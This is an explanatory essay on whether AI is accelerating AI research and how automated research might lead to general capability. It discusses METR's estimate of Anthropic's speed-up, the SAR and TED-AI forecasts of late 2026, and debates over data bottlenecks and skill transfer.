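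The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
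| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast before METR's report gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026.

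Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, although the report concludes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The public data alone would support a smaller figure, particularly if other companies' models are a fair comparison.

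If METR is right, researchers' work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the removed evidence. The argument has three steps:

- Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If software supplied half of the earlier growth, and growth in computing power has not changed, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
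- Better software depends on labour and on chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the increase in labour must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra puts the amount needed by now at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people can badly misjudge their own speed-up. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

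### How weak judgement and faster progress can coexist

One explanation is that people still provide the judgement, since a model's poor score on TASTE does little harm if people choose the projects. AISI's *Technical primer*, dated 30 November 2026, describes agents that write code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, while people set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Kanke cites an earlier assessment in which METR found no sign that any of four leading companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend money.

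But help with coding alone probably can't explain a doubling. In Kwa's model, a tenfold increase in a researcher's output would require a hundredfold increase in code if AI gave no other help. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eightfold, although the amount of code was rising quickly. So either AI is also helping with other parts of research, Cotra's simple model overestimates the labour needed, or progress has not really doubled. Sherburn's results make the first explanation plausible, since designing experiments on a given problem is a large part of the work that remains once the code is written.

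An agent can also make up for poor judgement by running many experiments, if each one is quick and needs little compute. Suppose a good researcher's ideas succeed one time in five and an agent's one time in ten. If the agent tests 50 ideas while the researcher tests 10, it will find five improvements on average to the researcher's two. This works when a trial takes half an hour on one GPU. But when a training run needs a large share of a company's chips, the company can run only a few and has to choose them well.

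Faster progress does not require major inventions either. Epoch AI's test compared models with a new method good enough to publish, but a company can also improve its models through many small changes to data, settings and training tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. A few of those human decisions may still matter more than all the other decisions combined. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol further trained a smaller model, Luna, with only loose instructions. That is a limited case of one AI system producing another, but Sol used a known kind of training and did not have to invent a better one.

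A doubled pace does not show that *m* is greater than *β*, because a large one-off gain in labour would also speed up progress for a while. With a fixed supply of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if AI systems' taste kept improving fast enough. On Sherburn's measure, which is the closest to what the equation requires, the leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Sherburn compares the models' final scores instead, performance keeps doubling about every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because progress on a problem often slows late in a run, so a slightly better approach saves much computing power.

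Estimating *m* would also require knowing how much software efficiency rose over the same months. Sherburn's models worked on problems that someone else had chosen. On TASTE, which measures how well models choose between proposals, the newer models of November did no better than Fable 5.

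## From automated AI research to general capability in takeoff forecasts

A company that fully automated AI research would have a system that is very good at AI research, but not necessarily at law or medicine. Forecasts of a fast takeoff therefore need a second step, in which automated research produces systems that can do most other work too. People were already debating this step before today's language models existed.

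### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go entirely through self-play and became superhuman in three days. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which is known as "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the program was evidence against Hanson's view that progress would be more gradual.

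AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it played better than earlier versions that had learned from expert games. Its design was also simpler than theirs, and a single laboratory built it. This conflicted with Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, that progress in AI would depend on knowledge built up slowly in each field and on specialised components from many companies. In two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. None had redesigned itself, so Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains do not even require self-improvement.

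Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve, relative to everyone else, across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. In Hanson's view, AlphaGo Zero was another. Most software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and Hanson expected any system with broad abilities to be complicated too, as the human brain arguably is. A simple program that plays a single game well is weak evidence against this expectation.

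Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not general, but thought it was still evidence about how fast abilities can grow and how widely one method can apply. The method later worked for chess and shogi, but each game required training a new network.

Later developments partly support each side. A single neural network design, the transformer, now underlies models that do many kinds of work, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But AI companies also buy training environments for individual skills from specialised suppliers, which looks more like the economy Hanson described.

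Yudkowsky also anticipated the stronger objection that the real world may be full of facts an AI cannot learn quickly, however fast it thinks, because people took centuries to collect them. In Go, by contrast, the rules contain everything a player needs to know. He doubted the objection, and challenged sceptics to write down their assumption and watch for evidence against it. A version of this objection is now the main argument against the idea that automated research will quickly lead to general capability.

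### Two milestones and the parameter between them

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places the step from automated AI research to general capability between two milestones, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). It defines both by what the system could do if it existed in the present day.

- **SAR.** Placed in a leading AI company, the system would show as much research taste as a staff in which every researcher was as good as the company's best. It would do this with 1% of the company's computing power. It would also have to be able to take over all the company's coding, with 5%.
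- **TED-AI.** With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's computing power for AI.

A system could qualify as a SAR without knowing any law or medicine. The definition of TED-AI is broader, but the three months of preparation make it easier to meet. A system that lacks some skills on the first day could still qualify by learning new jobs quickly, or by using the company's resources to train itself for them.

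The gap between the two milestones in the model depends on the number of "median-to-top-human jumps above SAR needed to reach TED-AI", a parameter that a reader named in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* after discussing the model with members of the group. One jump is the distance between a company's median researcher and its best. According to the reader, the model assumes that the best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, meaning that each experiment they choose is worth 3.7 times as much. Each further jump multiplies this by 3.7, so a system one jump above SAR would have about 14 times the median researcher's taste, and a system two jumps above would have about 51 times.

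The model counts an AI as an expert in virtually everything once its research ability is a certain distance above the best human's. It doesn't simulate the AI learning to practise law, for example. The forecasters describe this translation from research ability to general capability as "very rough" and say the same of their calculation of the general milestones. That distance is listed among several parameters that could stretch the time between full automation of coding and superintelligence to more than six and a half years.

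Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, identifies a related gap in the model, which assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data are a poor substitute for real data.

One reasonable argument for linking the milestones in this way is that better research can improve how a model learns, which could help it in every subject at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a SAR as a system that takes over AI research "narrowly", but expects TED-AI to follow quickly because the SAR can build better AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, argued in 2025 that AI might not need to learn as efficiently as people do, because a company could pool the experience of all its deployed agents. The company could also make up for poor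 learning on the job by quickly building new training environments and updating the model. Kokotajlo was explaining how AI research might become automated, but a company could use the same methods to teach a model other jobs.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and the forecasters changed their view sharply. All the forecasters behind the November update now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Before the November update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a SAR only a 50% chance of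 arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI systems' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much research speeds up with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
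| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The six methods agree fairly well, but because they share much of their evidence, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among independent forecasts would be. The first four also stop at SAR. Davidson's model continues to superintelligence within about a year, and the AI Futures Model continues to TED-AI using the rough translation described above.

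The forecasts for TED-AI leave little time for the second step, from automated research to nearly all remote work. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If TED-AI cannot come before SAR, then TED-AI also arrives by that date in five out of seven cases where SAR does. The forecaster must therefore expect the second step to take months in most of those cases.

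In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report contains no evidence about the step from automated AI research to general capability. Many people with longer forecasts already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that this will quickly lead to general capability, because other fields need data that companies cannot collect quickly. A report on the pace of research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection is sound but limited. Faster research would bring TED-AI closer if the remaining obstacles were research problems, and METR did not study whether they are.

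Tadepalli also doubts that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration. As researchers become more productive, a company has reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as many as the earlier trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without more help from AI. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, far below the factor of seven that Tadepalli had earlier used to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration. The lower figure understates AI's total contribution because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

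Other forecasts differ about both steps. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In October, before METR's report, Lambert (2026) predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models would become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. Lambert expected this to make experiments much easier, but not to make models dramatically different in nature. Good ideas would become more valuable as they became easier to carry out.

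In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance, and the researcher Ege Erdil about a 20% chance, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and fold laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

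### A better learner or more data

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes why Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks general capability could follow quickly even if specific skills do not transfer. People show that much more efficient learning is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's driverless cars needed many orders of magnitude more. Automated researchers might develop a learning method as efficient as people's, mostly using data and environments made by AI.

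Davidson accepts that law and medicine require different skills, but an efficient learner would not have to start from scratch for each. If an AI could quickly learn to do legal work, play video games and predict new drugs, its learning method would probably work in general. Developers might then need only a small sample of human work to confirm that the method also works in other areas. This is the second of the three routes from a narrow gain to a general one, reached here through automated research.

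Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that missing data would slow the process even before AI research was fully automated. Designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters all take experience. Much of what people know about this work has not been written down, and some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet because nobody has done the studies. Learning more efficiently from existing data cannot fill these gaps.

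Reed gives the example of TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and imagines every employee wearing a camera, explaining their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. Reed suspects that a company would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use such unfamiliar data. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Reed also expects automated researchers to be less good at inventing entirely new approaches, which Davidson's argument requires.

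Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a supplier of training environments, told Transformer about a similar limit today. He said the company's work on defending models against malicious instructions requires experts at attacking them, and few are available to hire. Recordings of experts at work are usually too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre thinks this may change, but says that companies that try to go too fast now will produce "slop".

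Davidson and Reed could both be partly right, because efficient learning solves only some data problems. Suppose a model needs a million medical cases to learn a type of diagnosis, and hospitals record 5,000 suitable cases a year. Collecting enough would take 200 years. A model that needed only 1,000 cases would have them in about ten weeks. But if doctors cannot tell whether a new treatment worked until five years later, both models have to wait that long. Davidson's argument is strongest for work where companies already have useful records or can simulate the task well, and Reed's where the information comes slowly or exists only in people's heads.

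The evidence so far does not show that automated researchers can find the learning method Davidson has in mind. The gains in *LatentGym* occurred within series of similar tasks, and the models in Epoch AI's test fell well short of a training method that people had invented.

*我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), by 张, summarises a podcast discussion in which John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, raises another difficulty. He says companies need many people for the last stages of training because somebody has to decide how a model should behave in many different situations. He expects humans will still have to decide what people want, even if AI does all the technical work. Yet he also thinks AI may surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three or four years.

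### Why Patel's forecast became shorter

In December 2025, Patel argued that the spending on training environments is a reason to doubt short timelines. If companies still have to teach models one skill at a time, AI that can do most jobs is not close. Patel used robots as an example. People can learn to operate existing robots remotely with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough, but developers still collect data from a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

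Patel also found it "super implausible" that an automated AI researcher would work out how to learn efficiently. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated researcher would have to solve it while unable to learn as well as a child. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AI as capable as people within a decade or two.

Less than a year later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel thought AI might be only months away from matching the best human AI researchers, based partly on evidence that research was speeding up, including METR's report. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.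 At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to over $7,000 during the summer. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures measure how much researchers rely on AI, not how much it improves their results.

The other main reason was that, in about three years, models had gone from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous open questions in mathematics. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask profound new mathematical questions. But mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works. If persistent search and new combinations of known ideas are enough to find one, AI research may suit current models better than mathematics does.

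Patel supports this with the history of the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already seen the benefits of attention, its central mechanism. The example shows that an important advance can come from existing ideas, but Patel chose it with hindsight. A researcher at the time would have had to pick that combination of ideas out of many.

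Patel changed position because of an argument set out in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that narrow progress in AI research produces general progress in AI. Researchers first developed the transformer for translation and reasoning models for mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful far beyond those tasks. If automated research compressed the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, the next models would be better at nearly everything. The argument does not depend on evidence that practice in one subject now transfers well to others, and Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit Patel's videos.

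Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is finding a measure of general ability that a model cannot exploit, and then getting the data to improve on it. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Researchers could also train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. As for data, Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, but most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields.

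The study is relevant to Reed's objection, but it covers only public pretraining data, not the tasks that companies pay specialists to write for later stages of training. If those tasks account for much of GPT-6's advantage in practical work, automated AI researchers would need a substitute for the specialists to repeat that progress in a year. The video-game measure tests learning directly, but games give quick, clear feedback, which many jobs do not.

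### An example with 100 occupations

A simple calculation shows why the amount of transfer matters so much. Suppose an AI company has automated AI research and wants its model to do 100 occupations. The model's general training lets it do some of them without further work. The company trains it for the rest, five occupations at a time, with three months for each round. If *T* is the number of occupations that transfer reaches, then

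delay = (100 − *T*) / 5 × 3 months

| Occupations reached by transfer | Occupations left | Rounds | Delay with 3-month rounds | Delay with 1-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 40 | 60 | 12 | 36 months | 12 months |

With weak transfer, the delay is six times as long. Faster research can partly make up for this. If automated researchers cut each round from three months to one, the delay falls from 36 months to 12. The company could also train more occupations at once. At 20 per round, the remaining 60 would take three rounds, or nine months if each round still lasts three months.

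The calculation also shows how much transfer the definition of TED-AI requires. If the occupations are equally large, the model must be able to do 95 of them after three months of preparation. Transfer would first have to cover 90 if the model prepares for five occupations in a single three-month round, but only 80 if it prepares for five in each of three one-month rounds.

The people discussed above disagree about different inputs. Davidson expects *T* to be high, at least for digital work, because an efficient learner would pick up most occupations with little extra training. Patel's 2025 argument implied a low *T*, and also that 100 is too small, since each workplace has its own tasks to learn. Patel now expects automated research to improve the underlying model so quickly that its current narrowness matters much less. Lambert doubts that better engineering will change models that much.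 McIntyre's experience suggests that a shortage of experts limits how many occupations a company can train at once.

The AI Futures Project's model has none of these inputs. It represents the whole delay with a single parameter, so a forecaster who expects weak transfer can represent that only by setting TED-AI further above SAR.

Reed mainly disputes how far automated researchers can shorten each round, which depends on how much of the round is spent on research. Suppose research takes two of the three months and data collection takes one. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but leaves data collection unchanged, a round takes 1.2 months, and twelve rounds take a little over 14. If data collection takes two and a half months instead, the same speedup shortens a round only to 2.55 months, and twelve rounds take more than 30.
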